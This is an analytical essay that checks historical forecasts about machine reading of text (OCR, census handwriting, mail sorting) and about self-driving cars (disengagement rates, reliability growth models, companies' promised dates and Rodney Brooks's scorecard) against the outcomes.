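At the 1954 translation demonstration, an operator who knew no Russian typed in the sentences. According to Hutchins, Dostert expected machines to read Russian text directly in "possibly three to five years", which means by January 1959 at the latest.

Typing was a serious bottleneck. Kellogg (1960), in *Modern Trends in Character Recognition Machines*, pointed out that a keypunch operator managed 600 words an hour while translation programs ran at 10,000 to 20,000. One program could therefore keep between 17 and 33 typists busy. Kellogg, an officer in the Army Research Office, listed what the US Army needed from a page reader:

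| Requirement | Minimum | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per second | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors per 5,000 characters | 2 | 1 |
| Typefaces | One journal's | All journals' |
| Operating cost per word | ½ cent | 1/10 cent |
| Price of the machine | $500,000 | $250,000 |

No existing machine met even the Army's minimum in every row. The error rate was not the main obstacle, since one machine made only one error per 4,000 characters, which was better than the minimum. But that machine could read only typewritten pages in a single special typeface. Another machine was faster than the Army's optimum, but it read just 14 numeric symbols, one line at a time.

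Developers estimated that they could build what the Army wanted in 9 to 12 months. Kellogg was confident that automatic reading was possible, but warned of "a difference between a verbal estimate and a firm contract".

The warning was justified. Fifteen months later, the National Bureau of Standards' *Automatic Character Recognition* (1961), a survey by Mary Elizabeth Stevens, described several readers for Russian typefaces as still "approaching the stage of demonstration". Suppliers of page readers were by then quoting delivery times of 12 to 18 months. The expected wait had not become shorter, although these may not have been the machines Kellogg had described. Dostert's forecast and the developers' estimates both came true, but later than predicted.

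### Solved, in principle

Stevens wrote that the problem had been "solved, in principle, and in a variety of different ways" for high-quality print and a fixed set of characters. This was a fair description of the machines in use, because somebody could control what they had to read. *Reader's Digest* had installed one in 1955, and its manufacturer had more than 40 in service by 1961. Banks had begun printing numbers in magnetic ink, in typefaces designed for machines.

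Results were worse when nobody could control the quality of the print. Oil companies used machines to read carbon impressions of customers' charge plates, and the impressions arrived from service stations with smudges and greasy fingerprints. The US Navy tested a reader on cards typed in the field and told the typists not to type over their mistakes, but some did anyway. After the Navy had removed the badly prepared cards, the machine could read at least 80% of the rest. It got 0.33% of characters wrong, but because a card holds many characters, 3.03% of the cards contained an error.

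The bureau's previous survey, in 1957, was cautious. It saw good prospects for reading clean print with a limited set of characters, but expected full pages and foreign languages to need considerable work. Even so, Stevens found "rather less progress" by 1961 than might have been expected. Another surveyor, O. N. Minot, predicted in 1959 that machines would perform "much more complicated tasks" of visual recognition within two to five years, a forecast too vague to judge. Minot also thought that reading handwriting mainly needed an economic incentive, which looks too optimistic given how badly machines still read it in 1994.

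### The Nevada tests

From 1992 to 1996 the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, ran annual tests of software that reads printed pages, with funding from the US Department of Energy. To establish the correct text, Rice and colleagues had typists enter it four times, independently, and then reconciled the versions. They excluded equations, advertisements and anything a person could not read. In most of the tests they marked the blocks of text on each page, so the software did not have to find them.

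ExperVision's *Annual Test of OCR Accuracy by DOE & UNLV* lists the accuracy of each system in the first three years. ExperVision, one of the companies tested, gives higher page counts for 1992 and 1993 than Rice and colleagues, whose counts appear in the table. The last column converts the accuracy figures into errors per 2,000-character page.

| Year | Pages | Systems | Character accuracy | Errors per page |
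|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 132, scientific and technical | 6 | 99.13–99.77% | 5–17 |
| 1993 | 460, scientific and technical | 8 | 94.63–98.14% | 37–107 |
| 1994 | The same 460, plus 200 from magazines | 6 | 95.52–97.51% | 50–90 |

The best system in 1993 made about eight times as many errors as the best system in 1992. The software had almost certainly not become that much worse in a year, so the new pages must have been harder, and the table can't be used to measure progress. It does show roughly how far results on ordinary pages fell short of the Army's 1960 requirement, which allowed less than one error on a page of this length. Three decades later, the best result in the table was still about six times worse than the requirement.

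Rice and colleagues give only one clean comparison between years, for the magazine pages, which they used in both 1994 and 1995. Two companies' systems made 27 to 28% fewer errors than a year earlier, while a third company's made 6% more. A steady fall of 27.5% a year would halve the error rate in just over two years and cut it by a factor of 25 in ten. Anyone who projected that rate forward in 1995 would have been relying on one pair of tests and on the two companies that had improved.

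Average accuracy also hides large differences between pages. If a system is 99% accurate, five pages of 2,000 characters each will contain about 100 errors. In the Nevada tests, errors clustered on the worst pages, so about 55 of the 100 would typically be on one page and about 11 on each of the others. In the sample of technical documents, about 75 would be on the worst page and about 6 on each of the rest. A buyer who tried the software on one typical page would overestimate its accuracy.

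Scanning quality also mattered. Reducing the resolution from 300 to 200 dots per inch increased errors by about 50% on business letters and 75% on magazine pages, and tripled them on Spanish newspapers. Only two of the eight systems in the 1995 test got more than 90% of characters right on faxes sent at the standard setting.

The Information Science Research Institute (1994), which ran the Nevada tests, tried two systems in which different machine readers voted on the text. Both corrected a large share of the errors but helped less on degraded pages, where help was most needed, probably because all the readers tend to misread a broken letter.

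### How a machine reaches 99.999%

In about 1996, Herbert Schantz's trade article *Optical Character Recognition*, published by Data Collection Online, put the accuracy of commercial systems at "better than 99.999%". That is less than one error in 100,000 characters, or 50 pages of 2,000 characters each. The best system in the 1992 Nevada test made about 230 errors per 100,000 characters.

The two figures differ in how they treat rejects, which are characters the machine leaves unidentified. Schantz counted as errors only the misidentified characters among those the machine accepted, and gave the acceptance rate separately as 98 to 99%. In the 1992 Nevada test, every reject also counted as an error.

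Suppose a page has 1,960 clear characters and 40 doubtful ones, and that a machine misreads one in 100,000 clear characters but would get half of the doubtful ones wrong.

| What the machine does | How rejects count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | No rejects | 99% |
| Rejects the 40 doubtful characters | As errors | 98% |
| Rejects the 40 doubtful characters | Left out | 99.999% |

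All three figures describe the same machine and the same page. In the last two rows, a person still has to type 40 characters. The National Bureau of Standards survey gives an error rate of up to one in 500 for unchecked keypunching. At the upper rate, the typist would add about 0.08 errors per page, four times as many as the machine, and the finished text would be about 99.995% accurate.

A machine can only reach such figures if it is good at predicting which characters it will misread. The page readers in the Nevada tests were only moderately good at this. They could mark characters as doubtful, and a person who checked the most doubtful 0.5% of all characters, or ten on our page, could correct 20 to 45% of the errors. Schantz's figure was for machines that process cheques and payments, and he advised against using ordinary page-reading software where accuracy mattered most and there was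 no context to help.

For handprinted numbers, he gave a much lower standard. A good system would accept about 90% of characters and misread no more than 1% of those. Out of 1,000 characters, it would reject about 100 and misread up to nine. He ended by forecasting that the technology would be "better...much better" by 2000, which is **too vague to judge**.

Rejecting characters is often sensible, even at high rates. In 1961 it cost about $2,500 to have 100,000 words typed and checked. Stevens calculated that a machine could cut this cost by more than half even if it rejected 40% of the material. Machine reading would cost $100, at a tenth of a cent per word, and typing the 40,000 rejected words would add $1,000. Yet customers demanded error rates of one in 100,000 or better, far below those of their own typists, and also expected few rejects.

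### Handwriting on census forms

In 1992 and 1994 the US Census Bureau and NIST held two conferences to find out whether machines could take over typing handwritten census answers. For the first, companies and universities ran their systems on about 85,000 separate handprinted letters and digits. *The Second Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference* (Geist, Wilkinson and colleagues, 1994) reports the conclusion that recognising isolated characters was "essentially a solved problem".

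*Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* (Wilson, Geist and colleagues, 1996) reports that more than half of the entrants got fewer than 5% of digits and fewer than 20% of lower-case letters wrong. Isolated letters are hard for people too. A technician who could take as long as he liked over the difficult ones still got 8.6% of the lower-case letters wrong. The best machines were about as accurate as the technician on letters, but people made less than half as many errors on digits.

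For the second conference, the organisers used real answers from the 1990 census, in which people had described their jobs and employers. The software had to find the writing, separate the characters, recognise them and put the words together. Of the 25 groups that signed up, ten submitted results. The table gives the best system that met the deadline, for forms scanned from paper. An answer counted as wrong if it contained any mistake.

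| Share of answers rejected | Wrong answers among the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 39.7% |
| 40% | 12.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 3.6% |
| Census typists, none rejected | 8.5% |

Machines had matched people on separate letters but made almost five times as many mistakes on whole answers. Geist and colleagues thought separating the characters, which the first test had left out, was probably the hardest part. Wilson and colleagues found no correlation between how well organisations did at the two conferences, so the first results would not have helped a forecaster predict which systems would succeed at the second.

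The machines could still be useful. Geist and colleagues simulated a process in which the best system read the 40% of answers it was most confident about and typists entered the rest. The combined error rate was 8.3%, slightly lower than the typists' rate alone. Many of the same answers were difficult for both machines and people. The figures imply that the typists got about 4.2% of the answers the system read wrong, compared with the system's 3.6%, and about 11.5% of the rest.

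### Addresses on the mail

Postal services benefit from the same trade-off between rejects and errors. Stevens quotes a US Post Office official, Lieske, who would have accepted a machine that rejected half of its input, but added that "we can't afford very many misroutings". A clerk can sort a rejected letter in a few seconds, while a misrouted one may travel across the country and back. Addresses are easier for a machine to read than job descriptions, because it can check the town, state and postcode against one another and against a directory of real addresses.

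Even with these advantages, the US Postal Service was too optimistic. In 1995 the General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, reported that postal automation was taking longer and saving less than expected. Machines later improved and now read most handwritten addresses, but this happened later than expected.

### From garbled letters to plausible words

Older OCR software often made obvious mistakes, such as writing "markars" for "markers" or putting a special symbol where it could not identify a letter. Such errors are a nuisance, but the reader can tell that something is wrong.

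Engineers have long used context to try to remove reading errors. Stevens gave the example of a machine that reads "acoui" at the start of a word. No English word begins that way, so the "o" should be a "q". Most of the census systems went further and compared their readings with lists of words and phrases from earlier census answers. This corrects many mistakes, but when it fails, the output may be a plausible answer that the respondent didn't write. Geist and colleagues warn that a longer list covers more of the true answers but contains more phrases that are easily confused.

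The vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 rely on context much more. They take an image and write out the text piece by piece, using both the image and learned patterns in which words usually follow one another. This lets them read handwriting that the 1994 systems could not have read, including the handwriting in many historical documents. It also means they can fill a smudged or torn passage with fluent text that was never there, much as chatbots invent facts.

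If a parish register records a payment of "17 shillings to Jas. Horne" and a model writes "11 shillings to Jas. Home", the model has made three errors in 26 characters, because "m" for "rn" counts as two. A spelling checker would flag none of them, and a historian who copied the line would have the wrong sum and surname. If the model had written "1# shillings to Jas. Ho##e" instead, the character error rate would have been the same, but the historian would have known to check the original. A model may also modernise old spellings, which removes evidence that some historians need.

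Character error rate is therefore a worse guide to how useful a transcript is than it was in the 1990s. A current model may make far fewer mistakes than older software, but a reader may have to compare the whole transcript with the image to find them.

### Which documents were solved?

By 1996, Wilson and colleagues considered the basic problem of reading machine print solved "with sufficient accuracy" that only tests of 10,000 characters or more were still informative. A year later one of them, Michael Garris, published a small experiment with Janet and Klein (1997) that supports this claim only for good copies. They tested three commercial products on pages from the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, in three sets of decreasing quality. Character error rates ranged from 1% to 74%.

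The table judges the claim that machines had solved the reading of text, using the evidence from the time when people made it.

| Type of document | Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled print in a special typeface | Solved in principle, 1961 | One error per 4,000 characters in 1960 | Met |
| Ordinary print, good copies | Basic problem solved, 1996 | Error rates down to about 1% | Met only on narrow terms |
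| Ordinary print, poor copies | The same claim, read broadly | Error rates up to 74% | Not met |
| Separate handprinted characters | Essentially solved, 1994 | Level with people on letters, behind on digits | Met only on narrow terms |
| Handwritten answers on forms | Solved, if the claim about characters extends to words | 39.7% of answers wrong, against 8.5% for typists | Not met |

Current models would do much better in the lower rows. For most purposes, it is now reasonable to call the problem solved for clean modern print. That claim is still too strong for damaged pages and difficult old handwriting, where even a good transcript needs checking against the original.

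## Self-driving cars: predicting the disengagement rate

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, the times when the person behind the wheel took over. Claims Journal (2020) described the figures as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, cut its rate by three quarters between 2015 and 2016. A forecast that assumed the same pace would soon have been wrong. A more careful statistical forecast is fairly accurate until 2020, then fails too. By then Waymo was carrying passengers in cars with nobody behind the wheel.

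### What counted as a disengagement

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". Each year companies had to report the cause of every disengagement, the kind of road, and whether the car or a person had initiated it. They also had to report how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. The reporting year ran from December to November.

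The companies decided which takeovers met the definition. A test driver who brakes because a cyclist wobbles may have prevented a crash or just been nervous. Developers can later estimate what the car would have done without the driver. Waymo said in *Accelerating the pace of learning* that it set its thresholds "conservatively", but outsiders could not check this.

Even the regulator, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), was inconsistent about what the rule covered. Its 2026 *Final Statement of Reasons* described the rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which is much broader than the definition in the regulations. Two companies with identical cars could have reported very different rates, depending on which reading they followed.

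Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove, so nobody could calculate separate rates for freeways and city streets. A company could improve its disengagement rate just by testing on easier roads.

Comparing companies by their disengagement rates can be misleading. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, compiled the 2025 figures from these reports. Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement, Waymo 19,234 and the delivery-robot company Nuro 646. These averages do not establish that Zoox's cars were three times as reliable as Waymo's or 94 times as reliable as Nuro's.

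Developers had been complaining about the disengagement rate for years. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) reports that they considered disengagements neither a relevant nor an accurate measure of technical progress. Companies with poor figures had a motive to say so, but Waymo, whose figures were among the best, also said the reports did not reflect its testing programme as a whole.

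### Waymo's rate, 2015 to 2025

Comparing one company with itself over time avoids some of these problems. The table covers eight of the eleven reporting years.

| Year to November | Test miles in California | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 424,000 | 341 | 0.80 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 0.20 |
| 2017 | 352,000 | 63 | 0.18 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 0.09 |
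| 2019 | about 1.45 million | about 110 | 0.076 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 0.033 |
| 2021 | about 2.3 million | 292 | 0.126 |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 0.052 |

The rates up to 2018 come from Waymo, and the 2017 count comes from The Robot Report. The 2019 rate matches the 76 per million miles that *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives for the best manufacturer that year. The 2020 figures come from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), and the 2021 figures come from a Verge article reposted by techyes.

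Someone who saw the first two rates in early 2017 could have expected the rate to keep falling fourfold every year. Their forecast for 2018 would have been 0.8 / 4^3, or 0.0125 disengagements per 1,000 miles. The actual rate was about seven times higher. Their forecast for 2020 would have been 0.0008 per 1,000 miles, or one disengagement in 1.3 million miles, and the actual rate was more than forty times higher. The decline had already slowed in 2017, when the rate fell by only about a tenth.

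The pace of improvement isn't stable over longer periods either. From 2015 to 2020 the disengagement rate halved about every 13 months, but from 2015 to 2025 it halved only about every two and a half years. Monthly figures vary even more. In November 2017 Waymo drove 30,517 miles with a single disengagement, a rate it did not match over a whole year until 2020.

Waymo attributed the 2021 jump to introducing a new vehicle. In early 2019 it had warned that disengagements would occur whenever it expanded into new territory or gave the cars new skills, and had called them "a good thing" because they revealed problems to fix. Liberman's rule of steady decline came from fields where every team faced the same test year after year. Waymo kept making its test harder, so even steady improvement in the cars would not have produced a steadily falling rate.

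### A forecast borrowed from software testing

Software engineers have long used reliability growth models to predict how often a program will fail as they find and fix its faults. *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018) applied two of these models to the California reports. The data covered 1.4 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and about 141,000 by those of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Merkel treated each disengagement as a failure and used miles driven in place of time.

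The Musa–Okumoto model assumes that the failure rate falls by the same proportion after every failure:

rate = λ0 × e^(−θμ)

Here λ0 is the rate at the start, μ is the number of failures so far, and θ determines how much each failure lowers the rate. The expected number of failures after τ miles is then:

μ(τ) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ0θτ)

In the model, failures become rarer as testing continues but never stop. After many miles, the rate is roughly 1/(θτ), so halving it requires doubling the total distance driven, and each halving takes twice as many miles as the one before. The model is therefore much more pessimistic than a forecast that the rate will halve at regular intervals.

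The Gompertz model uses an S-shaped curve:

μ(τ) = a × k^(b^τ), with b and k between 0 and 1

In this model, *a* is the total number of failures that will ever occur. Failures can become more frequent at first, while testers learn how to find them, and later almost stop.

Merkel first fitted both models to all the data. The Musa–Okumoto model was off by an average of about 2.5 disengagements for each company, and the Gompertz model by 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. Merkel then fitted them to only the first two thirds of the monthly figures and compared the results with the whole record. The fitting program could not find a plausible Gompertz curve for either company. The Musa–Okumoto curve was off by an average of 2.9 disengagements for Waymo and 2.8 for Cruise. It predicted too few later disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise.

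This test was fairly easy because the model had to predict the running total, and most of Waymo's 528 disengagements happened before the months Merkel held back. A forecaster could get the total nearly right and still be far off about the rate in those last months.

The reports published since then allow a harder test, which is not in Merkel's paper. A Musa–Okumoto curve that passes through Waymo's running totals for November 2015 and November 2017 starts at 2.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and each disengagement lowers the rate by about 0.6%. The table compares the curve's predictions for the miles Waymo later drove with the actual rates and with the fourfold annual fall.

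| Year | Fourfold annual fall | Musa–Okumoto | Actual rate per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.0125 | 0.084 | 0.09 |
| 2019 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.076 |
| 2020 | 0.0008 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| 2021 | 0.0002 | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| 2025 | under 0.000001 | under 0.02 | 0.052 |

The model did well for three years, given that it used only two points and that Waymo more than tripled its annual mileage in 2018. But in 2021 the actual rate was more than four times the prediction. Fitting the curve to the totals for 2016 and 2017 instead raises the predictions for 2018 to 2021 by nearly half, but the actual 2021 rate is still about three times the prediction.

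Merkel had anticipated some of the difficulties. Waymo was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, which did not require disengagement reports, and was fixing faults found in simulation and on a private track. California miles were therefore only a rough measure of how much work had gone into the cars. Merkel also doubted that the data could show whether the models would stay accurate until the cars were reliable enough for commercial service.

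*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) compared several growth models on Waymo's data. Most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, and Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated. After being corrected for their past errors, the models predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If disengagements occur at random, that implies an average of about 10,000 to 11,500 miles. Waymo's average for 2018 was 11,017 miles.

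That may not have been a forecast, although it looks like an excellent one. The researchers say their data cover 51 months, which would include 2018, but their count of 528 disengagements equals the total from Waymo's first three reports, which end in November 2017. Either way, they published after the 2018 result was known.

They considered such models useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. A growth model is fitted to data from earlier versions of the software, so if a new version is worse, the model's predictions won't reflect that until the new version starts failing. Waymo's new vehicle in 2021 was a good example of the risk they had described.

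### Cars with no driver to take over

The definition of a disengagement covered driverless test cars when safety required someone to deactivate the autonomous system. But a driverless car that cannot handle a situation may stop, or keep driving itself with advice from a remote assistant. Neither necessarily counts as a disengagement, even if the car blocks a street for twenty minutes.

A more serious gap was that companies had to report disengagements only under testing permits. The reports left out miles driven and failures under deployment permits, which allow commercial service. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) shows that total test mileage fell from more than 9 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, by San Francisco's transport planning agency (SFCTA), says the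 drop was probably due to Waymo moving from testing to deployment.

Waymo's reports still covered only the miles it classed as testing, which probably included more new vehicles and unfamiliar areas. The disengagement rate could therefore stay level or rise while the cars in commercial service improved, and readers couldn't use it to tell whether those cars were getting worse.

In April 2026 California adopted rules that replace disengagement reports. The DMV had concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies testing cars must instead report:

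- **System failures.** A test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car stopped in traffic and needed a person to move it. The company must give the length of the stop and state whether the car blocked emergency vehicles.
- **Hard braking.** On a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, the car braked at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slowed by 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) or more.
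- **Mileage.** Companies list test miles with and without a driver separately.

Companies must also submit crash reports, and police can issue notices when a car breaks traffic law. The requirements for the four items above took effect 120 days after the rules did. In February the DMV had said it also planned to collect data on failures, immobilisations and mileage from commercial service, which would close the largest gap in the old reports.

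Companies must now report a system failure even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened. That removes one of the judgements that made the old figures hard to interpret. But if a test driver takes over because the car has made a dangerous choice, the company still has to decide whether a malfunction caused that choice. Some near misses that counted as disengagements may now go unreported.

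### From disengagements to crashes

The public cares about crashes, but they are rare, and deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety.

If the chance of a fatality in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, the cars have to drive far enough that a fleet with that rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

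n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny, this simplifies to n = 3/F. Conversely, after n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The table applies the formula to that rate and to Kalra and Paddock's figures for reported injuries and crashes.

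| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Fatality | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatality. That gave an upper bound of about 230 fatalities per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. The cars may have been much safer than that, but they had not driven far enough to show it.

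A real fleet will have some failures. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a human-level fatality rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and be involved in 96 deaths, before anyone could estimate that rate to within 20%. They concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before companies sold them.

Other evidence can reduce the distance required, but how much depends heavily on how far an assessor already trusts the car. Zhao and colleagues calculated that an assessor who is already 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver would need only 69 million miles without a fatality, while one who is 10% sure would need 476 million. Merkel hoped to reduce the distance by counting miles driven with earlier versions of the software, but this works only if the growth model stays accurate when the software changes.

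The disengagement rate did not move with the crash rate, though disengagements are a tempting substitute for crashes because they are much more common. Google's cars had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, or about 0.008 per 1,000 miles, while the disengagement rate in the 2015 report was almost a hundred times higher. Merkel cites an analysis by Favarò and colleagues, which found that crashes rose in proportion to miles driven until 2017. The crash rate therefore stayed about the same while the disengagement rate fell by more than three quarters.

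Merkel had a reasonable explanation. Test drivers had probably prevented many crashes in the early years, and other motorists had caused some of the crashes that did happen. The crash rate therefore depended on the test driver and other traffic as well as the car.

The disengagement rate also depends on the test driver. Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes fail to notice a danger that passes without harm. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so the rate can fall partly because they miss more dangers. A company can also lower the rate by telling its drivers to intervene less.

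Research reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that cars were initiating fewer disengagements than before, but people were still initiating them often. The review attributes this to a continuing lack of trust in the cars. Another possibility is that the cars had become better at avoiding only the problems they could detect.

### What the trend predicted about driverless service

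The early reports helped identify the leading companies. According to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), only Waymo and Cruise had figures that suggested real capability, with Zoox behind them. All three later carried passengers in driverless cars. However, these companies also stood out for the number of miles they drove, so the disengagement rate may have added little information.

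Cruise's and Waymo's disengagement rates did not indicate which company would last. In 2019 Cruise had 0.082 disengagements per 1,000 miles, according to a Verge article reposted by thevergetoday, almost the same as Waymo's 0.076. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, while Waymo's service kept growing.

The disengagement rate also did not predict when driverless service would begin. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, when its California rate was at its lowest. The rate nearly quadrupled in 2021, but within two years Waymo was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco.

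The human crash rate would have been a natural threshold for the disengagement rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggested that regulators might soon be able to require a disengagement rate "proportionate" to it, but also warned about the limits of the data. Kalra and Paddock's figure for reported crashes is 0.0019 per 1,000 miles. If Waymo's disengagement rate had kept falling fourfold each year, it would have reached that level in about 2020. The Musa–Okumoto curve fitted to the reports up to 2017 reaches it only after Waymo has driven about 89 million test miles in California, more than sixty times its total as of those reports.

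In 2025 Waymo's disengagement rate was still 27 times the human crash rate, and Zoox's was about nine times. Both companies were carrying passengers without a driver by then, so driverless service did not require disengagements to be as rare as human crashes.

The simple extrapolation was far too optimistic. The growth model's forecast was met only for about three years of testing in one state.

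## Self-driving cars: promised dates and measured safety

In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, three years after Brin's deadline. Several carmakers missed their deadlines by more, and one prominent sceptic expected an important step about eight years later than it happened.

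A forecast of "self-driving cars" can refer to three different achievements:

- **A car that drives itself somewhere.** In October 2015 a Google car carried a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin with nobody else on board.
- **A paid service without drivers in chosen cities.** Waymo has offered one since 2020. It was open to the public in 14 US cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.
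- **A car that drives anywhere.** Nobody has built one, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers.

### Promises from Google, Tesla, Ford and Cruise

| Forecast | What it required | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google, 2012: self-driving cars for ordinary people | Service in chosen cities | 2017 | Three years late |
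| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015: his son won't need a driving licence | Driving almost anywhere | 2019 | Not met |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | Driving anywhere | 2017 | Not met |
| Ford, 2016: robotaxis in high volume, with no steering wheel | Service in chosen cities | 2021 | Not met; Ford gave up in 2022 |
| General Motors, Cruise's owner, 2017: robotaxis at scale in dense cities | Service in chosen cities | 2019 | Small service three years late; never at scale |
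| Musk, 2019: over a million robotaxis | Driving almost anywhere | 2020 | Not met; about 1,000 in October 2026 |
| Musk, 2025: robotaxis for half the US population | Service in many cities | End of 2025 | Not met |

Brin's forecast came true on time if rides with a test driver at the wheel count, since Waymo began offering them to members of the public around Phoenix in April 2017. Urmson, who led Google's engineers, was describing a goal when he told an audience in March 2015 that his 11-year-old would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen.

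Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis depended on a software update that would let Tesla owners hire out the cars they already had. The number of robotaxis could have jumped almost immediately if the software had worked, but would stay at zero until it did. In July 2025 Musk forecast a "hyper-exponential" expansion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). A year later Tesla served only a handful of cities in Texas and Florida, and often only their outlying areas.

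General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch a self-driving taxi service in 2019. Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, dropped that date in July 2019. In June 2022, Cruise began charging for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco.

All seven forecasts were too optimistic. Google and Cruise were wrong by about three years on when a limited service would begin, and the car that drives anywhere, which Musk forecast in 2015, is now nine years overdue. Waymo's recent short-term promises have been much more reliable. For example, it added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as it had said it would.

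### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) that he was reacting to "an immense amount of hype". In most of the predictions, he said that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year.

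| Brooks's prediction for US cities | No earlier than | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Waymo near Phoenix, October 2020; Cruise in San Francisco, 2022 | Met, unless Phoenix's suburbs count |
| Such services over wider areas in ten major cities | 2025 | Waymo in 14 cities by September 2026 | Met |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Far from 50 cities in 2026 | Not yet due |
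| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by 2024 | Not met; eight years too pessimistic |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) qualifies the last verdict. He agrees that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted, but objects that people help the cars remotely. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door.

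His first objection is a fair criticism of what companies promised in 2018, when "self-driving" implied that the car needed no human help. It is a weaker defence of his own prediction, because he described the service he had in mind as what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do. Most passengers would say Waymo now offers that too. His strict definition also affects how he scores other people's forecasts. He lists twenty by executives, eighteen of them due by January 2026, and counts none as achieved, even late. Some might count as achieved late if a service with remote help qualified.

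Brooks sometimes judges his own predictions too harshly. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. In January 2025 he called this "way too optimistic", because their share was only 8.9% in the third quarter of 2024. The prediction is almost certain to come true as worded, but he judged it as if "no earlier than" meant "in about".

He predicted how slowly the service would spread much better than how well it would work. His dates put driverless taxis in fifty cities four years before taxis that could stop anywhere in a single city, but Waymo offered flexible stops in San Francisco when it operated in only a few cities.

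He also made a new mistake in his latest scorecard, writing in January 2026 that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a robotaxi without a steering wheel. Tesla put a small number into commercial service eight months later.

### What the deadlines left out

A self-driving car can handle ordinary traffic for months and still fail in a rare situation. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Stopped cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service.

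Rare problems need few staff if they affect one car at a time. If 1,000 cars each need a minute of help per hour, they would keep about 17 people busy. But if a power cut means every car needs a minute of help every ten minutes, the company suddenly needs 100 people.

According to Waymo, an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. Brooks reports that robotaxis are believed to need help every few miles, but companies do not publish the figure. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Remote help doesn't make the crash statistics wrong, because a crash counts whether or not the car had help. It weakens the business case, however, because the company still has to pay people.

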